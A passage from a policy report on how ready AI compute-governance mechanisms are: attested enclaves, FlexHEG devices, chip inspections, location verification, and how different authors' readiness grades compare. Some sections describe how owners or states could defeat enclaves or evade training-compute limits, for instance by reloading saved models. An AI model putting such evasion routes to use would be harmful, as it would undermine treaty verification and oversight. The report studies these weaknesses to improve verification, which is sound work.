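| Company that owns the server but attacks only its software | Baker and colleagues report a limited open-source version of signed certificates for AI work. No published trial has an owner trying to forge them. | 4 | 0 |
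| Well-funded group that owns the server and attacks its hardware | University researchers have defeated the enclave with physical access. | 2 | −− |
| State that owns the server | The same attack would work, and the state might also interfere with manufacturing. | 2 | −− |

To move the second row to TRL 5, testers acting as the company would have to try to forge, alter and withhold reports while the enclave is connected to a verifier's checking system. A company willing to attack the hardware belongs in the third row.

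The bottom two rows get TRL 2 because their critical function is to produce a report that an owner with physical access cannot forge. TRL 3 requires proof that this function works, and the 2025 research is evidence that it does not. New hardware would probably be necessary, such as the hardened security module that CNAS proposes for every high-performance data-centre AI chip.

A verifier could also make attacks harder without changing the chip. If inspectors and tamper-evident cameras kept the owner from touching the server unobserved, even a state would have to rely mainly on software attacks or a backdoor. The grade might then be closer to the second row's, but it would depend on the inspectors and cameras as well as the enclave.

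### Grades that fall as attackers improve

According to Intel's notice, two earlier physical attacks worked only on an older generation of its server processors. The 2025 research extended one of them to newer generations. The newer enclaves had not changed, but the evidence that they could resist an owner with physical access was now weaker.

A secure enclave can be certified and still be unready for governance. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related security hardware.

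A vendor can sometimes restore the grade by updating the firmware, but flaws in the hardware itself usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Four million is roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, according to an estimate they cite. Ansari writes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

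On the scale by Hansen and colleagues, a technology becomes "outdated" when someone finds a devastating attack that nobody can fix, even if the technology is still at the research stage. The ordinary TRL scale has no such level, so a reviewer has to notice the new attack and lower the grade.

Security can improve too. Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone as an example. Hobbyists often bypassed its start-up protections in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated in several years.

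Published attacks set an upper limit on an enclave's readiness grade for treaty use. A state that discovers a better attack has good reason to keep it secret, so an enclave may already be less secure than it appears from published attacks. The parties to a treaty would therefore need an expiry date for each grade and another way to check compliance if the enclave failed.

### Does the standard scale already cover this?

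A defender of TRLs could reply that a second scale is unnecessary. GAO's guide already includes cyber adversaries in the conditions of use, and ISO allows a technology's level to drop when it moves to a more demanding use. On this view, anyone who gives Nvidia's enclave TRL 9 for treaty verification has chosen the wrong relevant environment.

The reply is partly right. The table above gives the enclave different TRLs for different opponents without changing the nine levels. But the standard definitions do not require a relevant environment until TRL 5. A strict grader could therefore give the enclave TRL 4 against every opponent, including a state, because it works in a laboratory where nobody attacks it. The table avoids this by treating resistance to the opponent as part of the critical function, a choice the definitions leave to the grader.

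Unlike a physical stress such as the vacuum of space, an adversary can also adapt and find new ways to attack. If a red team fails to break an enclave in three months, the result shows only that this team could not break it in that time with its equipment. A TRL 6 grade based on such a test should state the team's effort and the date, much as a Common Criteria evaluation records the strength of the attacker.

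Even a TRL assessed against the right adversary does not show why a mechanism is unready. Nvidia's enclave is a finished product, but it gets TRL 2 against a state because its protection is inadequate. A much stronger design that existed only on paper would also get TRL 2. A government would have to redesign the enclave's hardware but pay for a prototype of the paper design, so it needs the protection score as well as the TRL to decide what to fund.

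## How should a design be graded when its parts are at different levels?

A complete FlexHEG is at about TRL 2 because some of its essential parts, including the link that would let it control an AI chip, exist only as designs, though other parts are further along. The safest way to grade such a design is by its least mature essential part, with a separate grade for how well the parts work together. Some engineers instead combine all the levels into one score, but that score depends on distances between levels that nobody has measured.

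### The parts and what they do

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the device part by part. Its secure processor, which checks the AI chip's work, would have an open-source design so that rival governments could look for hidden functions and compare the design with scans of randomly chosen devices.

The interlock links the secure processor to the AI chip. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the interlock, so the secure processor could read the traffic and stop it if the work broke a rule.

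The tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both chips. In one type, any break in a mesh inside the walls changes the mesh's electrical resistance. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged. If the sensors detect an intrusion, a self-disabling device ruins the AI chip before the intruder can bypass the rules. The self-disabling device could do this by permanently setting thousands or millions of one-time switches spread through the chip's circuits.

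The rules also have to change as AI changes. The secure processor would accept new software only if at least k of n authorised parties had signed it, for instance five of seven governments. An owner who disliked a new rule might refuse to install the update, so the device could also require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest permitted software version. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop working.

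Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how these parts could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips:

1. When a chip starts, its interlock creates an identity for the session and sets the session's count to zero.
2. The interlock keeps a log of its own count and those of other chips, and attaches the log to the data it sends.
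3. A receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher count.
4. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 MB, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

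A developer could try to evade a limit by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. One remedy is to require a waiting period before unexplained data can be loaded. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if each run could use at most 10^26 operations and the waiting period was three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

### What prototypes have shown

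The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* graded the device's components between TRL 2 and TRL 6. Some test evidence has appeared since then, but most of it concerns individual components.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne report that by April 2025 there was a FlexHEG prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but they give no results for it. Such a device can help identify what a chip is doing, but it does not control the chip's data, so it does not test the interlock.

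The self-disabling device has had more direct tests. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), a security conference talk, describes attempts to destroy NVIDIA's P100, an older GPU, with small explosive devices. Some set-ups destroyed the chip, while others left it intact. The speaker, an engineer, considers the method suitable for immediate use, but leaves safe packaging and the connection to tamper sensors for future work.

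The start-up TamperSec is developing an enclosure for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h writes that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but he gives no test data. Another group has built a sensor that detects tampering from changes in radio waves inside a case. Petrie and Aarne note that its tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds that the original 2022 proposal assumed attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. But a determined attacker might build a replica of the case and practise on it.

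The table grades each part for use with an AI chip whose owner is a well-funded group willing to attack the hardware.

| Part | Public evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | Suitable processor designs exist, and a prototype monitors power use, without published results | 4, narrowly |
| Interlock | Petrie and Aarne describe several places to put it; no published test | 2 |
| Secure enclosure | Products protect small cryptographic processors; the radio sensor has worked in a laboratory | 3 |
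| Self-disabling device | Mixed results on one older GPU, without a tamper sensor | 3 |
| Update process with several signatories | Petrie and Aarne provide short pseudocode; updates signed by one manufacturer are routine | 2 |

The enclosure would also be at TRL 2 against a state. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures, but a year later Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could.

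### The weakest part sets a ceiling

Under ISO's rule that a system cannot rank above its weakest part, FlexHEG is at TRL 2 at most, which is consistent with Ansari's "requires R&D" grade. Improving the secure processor would not raise that limit.

The grader first has to decide which parts are essential. For example, the memo lists both a mesh and a radio sensor for detecting intrusion. If either would be enough, the grader should count the more mature one, and the radio sensor's weaknesses need not lower the device's grade. If the design needs both because each misses certain attacks, the grader should count the less mature one.

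The answer also depends on what the device is for. According to Petrie and Aarne, a version that must prevent future violations needs a self-disabling device, but one that only verifies past work can rely on tamper evidence instead.

FlexHEG's goals have changed as well. According to the memo, the device would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, concludes that key aspects of the original idea are probably infeasible in early versions. The group now expects occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Anyone grading "FlexHEG" therefore has to specify which version the grade covers, since the 2025 version requires less of the hardware.

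Scher and Thiergart avoid the problem of combining grades by rating related functions separately. They rate the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as Medium, with a range of one to five years, and that of chip identity verification as High, with a range of one to three years. A government that needs both functions should plan around the Medium rating.

### Grading the connections

The weakest-part rule gives only an upper limit on a design's level, because finished parts may still fail to work together. *From TRL to SRL*, a 2006 paper by Brian Sauser of the Stevens Institute of Technology and colleagues, introduced integration readiness levels (IRLs) for the connections between parts. In the later nine-level version, a connection is at IRL 1 when engineers have identified the interface, IRL 3 when the two technologies are compatible enough to work together in an orderly way, IRL 7 when tests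 have verified and validated the connection, and IRL 9 when it has worked in actual operations.

The connection between FlexHEG's enclosure and the AI chip's cooling system shows why this is useful. Manufacturers have sold secure enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades, and data centres already cool AI chips. But an Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which an enclosure can trap. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that two centimetres of copper between a 700-watt chip and its cooler would make the chip about 42°C hotter than the cooler.

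A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but then air or liquid would have to pass through the walls, and an attacker might use those openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the inner coolant in a closed loop and passing its heat to a second loop outside. Both the enclosure and the cooling system could have a high TRL before anyone had tried this arrangement.

The interlock has a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card, which connects the chip to other servers and which another manufacturer can replace. However, large cloud companies have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be costly to change. Petrie and Aarne say the "primary uncertainty" is how easily FlexHEG can be integrated with modern hardware and frontier workloads.

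### A three-part example

Sauser and colleagues also proposed a system readiness level (SRL), which combines the TRLs of the parts with the IRLs of their connections. The levels below are invented, and higher than FlexHEG's actual ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Item | Level |
|---|---|
| Secure processor | TRL 6 |
| Interlock | TRL 3 |
| Enclosure | TRL 6 |
| Processor–interlock connection | IRL 3 |
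| Processor–enclosure connection | IRL 6 |
| Interlock–enclosure connection | IRL 3 |

The weakest-part rule limits this device to TRL 3. To calculate the SRL, an engineer first divides every level by nine, so that each lies between 0 and 1. A part's score is its own TRL plus the TRL of every part it connects to, multiplied by the IRL of that connection. Dividing by the number of terms gives an average:

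processor: (6/9 + 3/9 × 3/9 + 6/9 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.41

interlock: (3/9 + 3/9 × 6/9 + 3/9 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.26

enclosure: (6/9 + 6/9 × 6/9 + 3/9 × 3/9) ÷ 3 = 0.41

The average of the three scores, 0.36, is the SRL of the whole device.

Suppose there is enough money to raise one part by three levels. Raising the processor from TRL 6 to TRL 9 increases the SRL to 0.432, while raising the interlock from TRL 3 to TRL 6 increases it only to 0.420. Finishing the processor therefore gives the higher SRL, even though the interlock would still be a laboratory proof of concept and the device could not reliably control the chip. Under the weakest-part rule, only upgrading the interlock would raise the design's grade.

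### Arithmetic on an ordinal scale

Edouard Kujawski, in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), objected to multiplying and averaging these levels at all. Both scales are ordinal, so any other increasing numbers would represent the same information but could produce a different ranking.

In the example, dividing by nine gives TRL 3 a value of 0.33, TRL 6 a value of 0.67 and TRL 9 a value of 1. With the same IRLs but larger early steps, the values might instead be 0.1, 0.6 and 1. The processor upgrade would then give an SRL of 0.374 and the interlock upgrade 0.378, so the preferred investment would change even though the device is the same.

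One response is to estimate the distances between levels, as Edmund Conrow did in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (2011). He used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements about pairs of items into numerical weights. His coefficients are easier to defend than equal spacing, which Mankins's cost estimates contradict. But the coefficients still rest on judgement, and there is little reason to think distances estimated for aerospace projects would hold for a device that must resist tampering by its owner.

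Defenders of the SRL reply that it is meant to track one system over time, not to compare unrelated systems, and that calculating it makes engineers examine every connection. They are partly right. If at least one level rises and none falls, the SRL rises however the levels are spaced, so it can show that a project has advanced. But it cannot reliably measure how far the project has advanced or, as the example shows, identify which of two upgrades is better.

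The lowest TRL and the lowest IRL avoid this problem because finding a minimum requires only the order of the levels. Reporting the two separately is better than taking the lower of them, since TRL 3 and IRL 3 describe different kinds of progress. In the example, a grader could report "lowest part TRL 3 (interlock), lowest connection IRL 3" and attach the full table.

### The cost in performance

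A part can pass its tests and still slow the AI chip too much for anyone to use it. FlexHEG would have to encrypt the data that leaves the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take:

share of computing power = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ chip's operations per second

If encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and the chip performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, encrypting the 900 GB per second that can pass over the fast links between GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting traffic with the chip's own memory would take about 11%, and encrypting traffic over the slower connection to the wider network would take only 0.5%. Dedicated encryption hardware could reduce this load.

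As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. If the same limits apply to lost computing power, an interlock on the network connection would be acceptable almost anywhere, while one that encrypts memory traffic would need strong political backing, even though both could have the same TRL. The estimates also leave out any delay from routing the traffic through the interlock. Ansari calls how much this routing would reduce performance an open engineering question.

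### Manufacture at volume

The US Defense Department grades production separately, on a scale of ten manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs). At MRL 4 a laboratory can produce the technology, at MRL 8 a pilot line is ready to begin low-rate production, and at MRL 10 a factory has demonstrated full-rate production. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Protecting every advanced AI chip this way would require manufacturing millions of enclosures.

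Rare faults also become expensive in a large fleet. If 0.1% of enclosures gave a false alarm each year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year to the self-disabling device, or $3 million at $30,000 per chip. A laboratory test of a few units could not detect a fault rate that low.

Building FlexHEG into the chip would make it harder to remove but slower to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding the device to finished chips would be faster, but someone could divert chips before they reached the assembly line and use them without restrictions, unless each chip was designed to run only with its own secure processor.

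Even MRL 10 would not show that a rival government trusts the factory. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of the components to check that they match the published design. They also expect international monitors would have to oversee production.

### How hard is the next step?

A funder also needs to know how likely the next stage is to succeed. In 1998 Mankins proposed a separate five-step measure, the research and development degree of difficulty. At the first step, a normal research effort has about a 99% chance of success. The chance falls to 90%, 80% and 50% at the next three steps and to 20% at the last, where the technology needs a fundamental breakthrough. James Bilbro, also of NASA, later developed a nine-level scale called the advancement degree of difficulty, which rates how far the work goes beyond what the developers have done before.

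How much work a part needs and how likely that work is to succeed are separate questions. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2–10 person-years for adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre chips and 10–40 for designing the secure processor. They expect recording exactly what the chips compute to take about 24 person-years, and checking those records automatically to take at least 14. They put the cost of a major effort at $10–100 million. A tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand an attack by a state might take few people and still fail, because nobody knows whether current methods can produce one.

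The interlock and the update process are both at TRL 2, but the interlock is probably much harder to develop. The update process requires several signatures instead of one, which is a modest extension of what manufacturers already do, and a small software team could test it on an ordinary processor. The interlock has to keep up with some of the fastest data links in computing, work with proprietary hardware and leave an attacker no other route into the chip. A funder who wants to find out early whether FlexHEG is possible should therefore start with the interlock, even though the update process would reach TRL 4 sooner.

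## Can a technology scale grade inspections, licences and other institutional measures?

A technology scale can grade institutional measures only in part. When researchers give such a measure a high grade, they usually mean that governments could use it without any new invention. That is largely true of data-centre inspections under an AI treaty. But no inspectorate exists, no agreement gives inspectors a right of entry, and no published trial shows that they would find hidden chips.

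### Institutions in the published tables

Barnett and colleagues give a High rating for technological readiness to periodic data-centre inspections, whistleblowers and espionage, in a table that also rates devices. Ansari puts physical inspection and export controls in the top tier, "currently deployable", which corresponds to TRL 7–9. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and chip counts as highly feasible in under a year.

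These measures are at very different stages. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, whereas treaty inspections of AI data centres have only been proposed.

Even a law in force may not achieve its purpose. Ansari points out that export controls assume a government can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries and stop barred customers from renting similar computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. Ansari cites another researcher's view that the controls have been "mostly successful", but smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced chips into China. The term "currently deployable" does not cover this dispute over how well the controls work.

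Ansari grades licensing of large training runs as "currently deployable" for reporting to a regulator and "requires R&D" for enforcement by hardware. The first grade relies on a computing threshold in the EU's AI Act and a US executive order of October 2023. Both created duties for developers, but neither required permission to train a model. Both also relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The US order was revoked in January 2025, which shows that an institutional measure can disappear quickly even when the technology behind it has not changed.

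Politics affects only some of the grades. Ansari gives remote disablement of chips a separate political grade, because few states would let a foreign power switch off their computers, but gives inspections a single grade, although they also need the host state's consent. Scher and Thiergart rate code review by inspectors only Medium, while noting that it is "not particularly difficult, technically". The main obstacle is how much access the inspectors would need.

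The ratings are just as inconsistent about effectiveness. Scher and Thiergart rate self-reported safety tests High, although they think such reports provide very little confidence on their own. They rate a method of detecting training from the number of chips in use Low, although it would take less than a year to implement. They seem to have done so because a state could easily defeat it by splitting up the work.

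### Before the first inspection

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspections could work. Countries would declare their data centres and chips, inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would watch the chips between visits. Before the first visit, the parties would need at least:

1. an agreement that allows inspections, and national laws that make private owners comply;
2. a definition of an AI chip and a rule for which data centres to inspect, a task that Barnett and colleagues themselves rate only Medium;
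3. a register of chips and their locations, although millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally;
4. a way to identify each chip, since a determined cheat can copy an ordinary serial number;
5. standards for what inspectors check and what counts as a violation;
6. trained inspectors, a budget and equipment that both sides trust;
7. rules on notice, access to rooms and records, and protection of trade secrets;
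8. a body that receives the findings and settles disputes.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) identify the fifth item as the main research gap. They say that the expertise for inspections exists but somebody still has to work out which standards to require.

The number of sites matters too. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, not all of which hold AI chips. At 18 inspections a year, visiting each one once would take about 28 years.

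Owners may also use the time before a visit to hide chips or alter records. Short notice would help, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows "challenge inspections" when one state suspects another. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and monitoring designed to detect deception. According to the framework, this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The grade of "currently deployable" must therefore refer to a simpler inspection.

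What inspectors can establish also depends on the rule they are enforcing. They can count chips by looking at them, but Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect a forbidden training run. Signed training logs are at TRL 2, so the weakest-part rule limits any inspection that depends on them to TRL 2 as well.

The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty shows how far preparations can go without legal authority. It has written procedures for on-site inspections of areas up to 1,000 square kilometres. But the treaty has not entered into force, so no state can request an inspection.

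### Which level would an inspection get?

On the standard nine-level scale, chip-counting inspections would get TRL 2, because researchers support the idea with precedents from other treaties rather than trials in AI data centres. Under ISO's rule, a good record of inspecting missiles would carry over only if counting chips were no more demanding than that. It may well be harder, because AI chips are small and look much like other computer equipment from a distance.

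Rating an inspection TRL 2 would be as misleading as Ansari's TRL 7–9. The lower half of the scale describes stages of invention that an inspection hardly goes through, so a funder who saw the rating might pay for laboratory research when the inspection mostly needs an agreement, staff and practice.

The upper half of the scale is more useful, because its main requirement is a test under realistic conditions. A red team could hide chips in a working data centre, swap labels and alter the register. Inspectors who knew nothing about the plan would then visit under the proposed access rules. The results should include the share of hidden chips found, the time taken and any false accusations. One exercise would give only a rough estimate. If inspectors found 9 of 10 independently hidden batches, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Wasil and colleagues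 also recommend red-teaming, but their version has researchers think through how a state might cheat.

Whistleblowing is harder to rehearse. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after helping to expose misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. This is good evidence that rewards can work in a country whose courts protect the informant. An engineer on a secret state project may have no safe way to contact an inspector and may face prison. Scher and Thiergart's proposal therefore includes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that resist state surveillance. The US programme has tested neither, so its success does not count as a test in a relevant environment.

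Intelligence agencies already exist, but they keep their methods and results secret, so a reviewer outside government could not check a grade for espionage. Wasil and colleagues note that classified sources are also a poor basis for open discussion between states.

### Societal readiness levels

Some funders use separate scales for the non-technical side of a project. Innovation Fund Denmark (2019) defines nine societal readiness levels, which measure how far society has adapted to a technical or social innovation. The table lists shortened versions of these definitions, applied to data-centre inspections.

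| Level | Definition | What it could mean for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the problem and society's readiness | States recognise a need to check each other's chips |
| 2 | Formulate the problem, a solution and its likely impact; identify stakeholders | Researchers propose inspections and list who would have to take part |
| 3 | Begin testing the solution with stakeholders | A data-centre owner and inspectors rehearse part of a visit |
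| 4 | Validate the problem through a pilot in a relevant environment | Inspectors make a pilot visit to a working data centre |
| 5 | Stakeholders validate the solution | Owners and governments approve the procedure |
| 6 | Demonstrate the solution with stakeholders in a relevant environment | Inspectors carry out a full trial and collect feedback |
| 7 | Refine the solution and retest if needed | Inspectors repeat the trial with revised rules |
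| 8 | Complete and qualify the solution and a plan for societal adaptation | Procedures, laws and staffing plans are ready |
| 9 | Prove the actual solution in a relevant environment | Inspections work under the agreement |

Public evidence puts inspections at level 2 on this scale too, but its next levels describe work that somebody has to do. The fund also expects a project with low societal readiness to have a better plan for the transition, and for inspections that plan could cover most of the eight items above.

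The scale accounts less well for cheating. Its stakeholders would include the state under inspection, which might approve a procedure because the procedure is unlikely to find anything. A weak inspection could therefore reach a high societal level. Societal level 9 also requires only a "relevant environment", whereas TRL 9 requires success in actual operation.

Funders use societal readiness scales. According to Science|Business, the Danish fund developed its levels to consider societal readiness when evaluating applications. Aarhus University's *Societal Readiness Level approach* describes a European Commission plan to test the idea in a few calls for climate, energy and transport research. Definitions vary, and TechEthos' *Societal Readiness Level* treats the level as one overall judgement of ethical, legal, social and economic factors. A low score of that kind would not show whether inspections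 lacked public support, a legal basis or money.

### The commercial readiness index

The Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) developed its commercial readiness index because TRLs did not cover what happens after a technology has been demonstrated. The index has six levels:

1. a hypothetical commercial proposition;
2. a small commercial trial;
3. commercial scale-up;
4. multiple commercial applications;
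5. widespread deployment driven by competition;
6. a "bankable asset class", which investors regard as carrying little technological or market risk.

ARENA offers its readiness tools to companies applying for its funding.

The index also scores each of eight indicators from 1 to 6, including regulation, stakeholder acceptance, costs, and the industry's supply chain and skills. IEA RETD TCP's *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017), a study of the index for an international renewable energy programme, explains that separate scores are useful because a technology may reach level 5 for technical performance but only level 2 for supply chain and skills, and so fail to spread. Inspections have a similar imbalance, since the method of counting chips is well understood but there are no inspectors.

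The study tested the index on German solar power and British offshore wind. In Germany, a 2004 reform of the guaranteed price for solar electricity helped raise the cost indicator from level 4 to level 5. The study found that the index could show such progress but not explain why a policy had worked. It also found that the scoring was subjective and that the indicators left out political support. That omission would be serious for inspections, which depend on states continuing to admit the inspectors.

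The six overall levels are a poor fit for institutional measures, because an inspectorate does not need to attract private lenders or face competition. The separate indicators are worth borrowing, especially those for regulation, acceptance and skills.

### Legal and organisational scales

Existing legal scales mostly don't grade the readiness of institutional measures. LIMAPS, a self-assessment tool from the European Commission (2022), scores how well the legal arrangements of digital public services let those services work together across Europe. It could reveal conflicting rules on sharing a chip register, but it does not assess whether inspectors have the legal power to enter a building.

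MultiRATE, an EU research project on police and other civil security technology, comes somewhat closer to grading institutional measures. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, it combines seven scales, including one for security and one for law, privacy and ethics. The scales could help assess the cameras and software that inspectors use. But they are meant for the products of security research, and a treaty inspectorate is a public body whose powers states have to negotiate.

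The organisational readiness scales in regular use are mainly for new businesses. SISP's *Sustainability Readiness Level (SRL) skalan* describes a Swedish framework, the KTH Innovation Readiness Level, that tracks progress from early idea to market along six dimensions. An inspectorate could also track several kinds of progress at once, but it would need its own criteria for independence, staffing and access.

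### One table for devices and institutions

Putting institutional measures and devices in one table could keep a government from waiting for a device it does not need. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for better technology. In 2024 they thought inspectors could start locating chips immediately if states admitted them, while secure on-chip methods were at least two years away.

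A shared label can make an untested institution look as proven as a tested device. Ansari's top tier includes both physical inspections and cloud billing records, which companies use every day. Barnett and colleagues say they grade only "technological readiness", but that qualification is easily lost when someone copies the word "High" into a briefing.

A single table can avoid this by splitting the grade:

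| Measure | Is invention needed? | Is there an organisation to run it? | Is there legal authority? | Evidence that it catches cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection under a treaty | Little; secure chip identities would help | No | No | No published trial |
| Whistleblowing about treaty violations | No | Not for an AI treaty | No treaty protection | US securities cases, but none involving secret state AI projects |
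| US export controls on chips | Not for the controls; better tracking would help | Yes | Yes | Mixed, given the scale of smuggling |
| Reporting large training runs in the EU | Not for reporting; independent checks need more research | Yes | Yes | Relies on developers' own figures |
| Chip location verification against a state | Yes, a key that a state cannot extract | No | No | No published trial |

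In this format, inspections and chip location verification share three gaps, but only location verification also needs a technical breakthrough. A government cannot create a treaty right of entry on its own, but it could pay now for a trial inspection with a willing data-centre owner and a red team that hides the chips.

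## Are grades by different authors comparable?

Grades by different authors are only roughly comparable. Three published sets of grades put the main mechanisms in much the same order, but a mechanism can be "High" in one set and "Low" in another even when the graders agree on the facts. Matching grades are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the graders relied on the same few papers and sometimes on one another.

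### Six mechanisms side by side

The table lists six mechanisms that at least two of the three groups rated. If a group rated only one version of a mechanism, or something different from what the row name describes, brackets show what it rated.

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | High (tracking shipments through suppliers) | Near-term; currently deployable (analysis of trade data) |
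| Location verification | High, 2–4 years (pings) | Low (secure hardware) | Near-term (software); requires R&D (tamper-resistant hardware) |
| Secure enclaves | Medium, 1–4 years | Not rated | Requires R&D (proving what a chip ran); near-term (attestation with commercial enclaves) |
| Training transcripts | High, under 1 year (keeping them); Medium, 1–5 years (checking them by re-running) | Not rated | Requires R&D (proof of training) |
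| FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Low (any hardware-enabled monitoring or restriction) | Requires R&D |
| Data-centre inspection | High, under 1 year (counting chips) | High | Currently deployable |

Most of these rows compare grades for different things. For the registry, Scher and Thiergart rated a rule that owners must register their chips with a regulator, while Barnett and colleagues rated tracking shipments with the help of manufacturers and distributors. Ansari's grade may be lower because it takes into account more ambitious registries, including ones that would identify each chip by tiny physical differences left by manufacturing, a technique that still needs research.

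Scher and Thiergart have separate entries for keeping a detailed record of a training run and for checking whether that record is true. They rate the first High and the second Medium. The Medium grade is the one to compare with Ansari's "requires R&D" for training transcripts. The High grade doesn't conflict with Ansari's because it is for a different task.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* has no column because it grades components, not the whole device. It lists location verification as an optional component, but its examples use satellite signals, so even that grade would not belong in the same row as pings.

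### How location tracking went from High to Low

The largest gap in the table is between two papers that Aaron Scher co-wrote within eight months. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated ping-based location tracking High. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated hardware-enabled location tracking Low. The difference has at least five possible reasons, two of which are enough to explain it.

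The grades differ partly because the papers graded different versions of location verification. Scher and Thiergart's entry describes servers that ping chips, which they thought might work without replacing any hardware. The 2025 entry describes secure hardware features and gives FlexHEG as the example. Scher and Thiergart rated FlexHEG only Medium, and location verification that depends on a FlexHEG cannot be easier to build than the FlexHEG. If both papers had graded the FlexHEG version, the gap between their grades would shrink from two steps to one.

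The change in definitions is enough to explain the remaining step. A device that nobody has built can be Medium under the 2024 definitions but is Low under the 2025 ones, so both grades could describe the same FlexHEG on the same day. This does not rule out a change in Scher's view between the two papers, because Barnett and colleagues do not give reasons for individual grades.

The assumed opponent also affects the grades, but its effect is harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to resist a state were at least two years away. Their estimate for pings also starts at two years, so they probably accounted for the opponent in the timescale and left the label at High. Anyone who copies only the label therefore leaves out the effect of the opponent. Barnett and colleagues' definitions do not mention an opponent.

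Assumed political will also affects the years more than the label in this case, but elsewhere it can change the label too. Chip factory inspections fell from "High, under 1 year" in the 2024 paper to Medium in the 2025 one, although the two entries describe nearly the same job. Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments would readily supply thousands of staff, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat a need for significant effort as a reason to choose Medium. However, they applied this rule unevenly, rating data-centre inspections High even though those would also take significant effort.

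Publication dates explain little of the difference between the grades. Technologies usually mature, so eight more months should have raised the grade unless someone had discovered a new attack, and neither paper reports one. Ansari's more favourable 2026 grade relies mainly on Brass and Aarne's 2024 design study, which described software-based pings as feasible and cheap, and does not reflect a newer prototype.

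That study does not support the TRLs attached to Ansari's grade. Even TRL 4, the bottom of the "near-term" band, requires a successful laboratory test, but Brass and Aarne offered only a design, network measurements and cost estimates. The tier's wording fits better, because the remaining work was mostly engineering. Readers would therefore draw different conclusions from the same grade depending on whether they want to know what has been built or what remains to be done.

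Ansari avoided much of the confusion by giving two grades, one for software and one for tamper-resistant hardware. The software grade can be compared with Scher and Thiergart's High, and the hardware grade with Barnett and colleagues' Low. When the grades are paired this way, the three papers broadly agree that the simple version mostly needs engineering and that the version that could withstand a determined owner does not yet exist.

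All three papers cite Brass and Aarne on location verification. They give it different grades based on the same study, so a disagreement between graders does not show that they have different evidence.

### When agreement misleads

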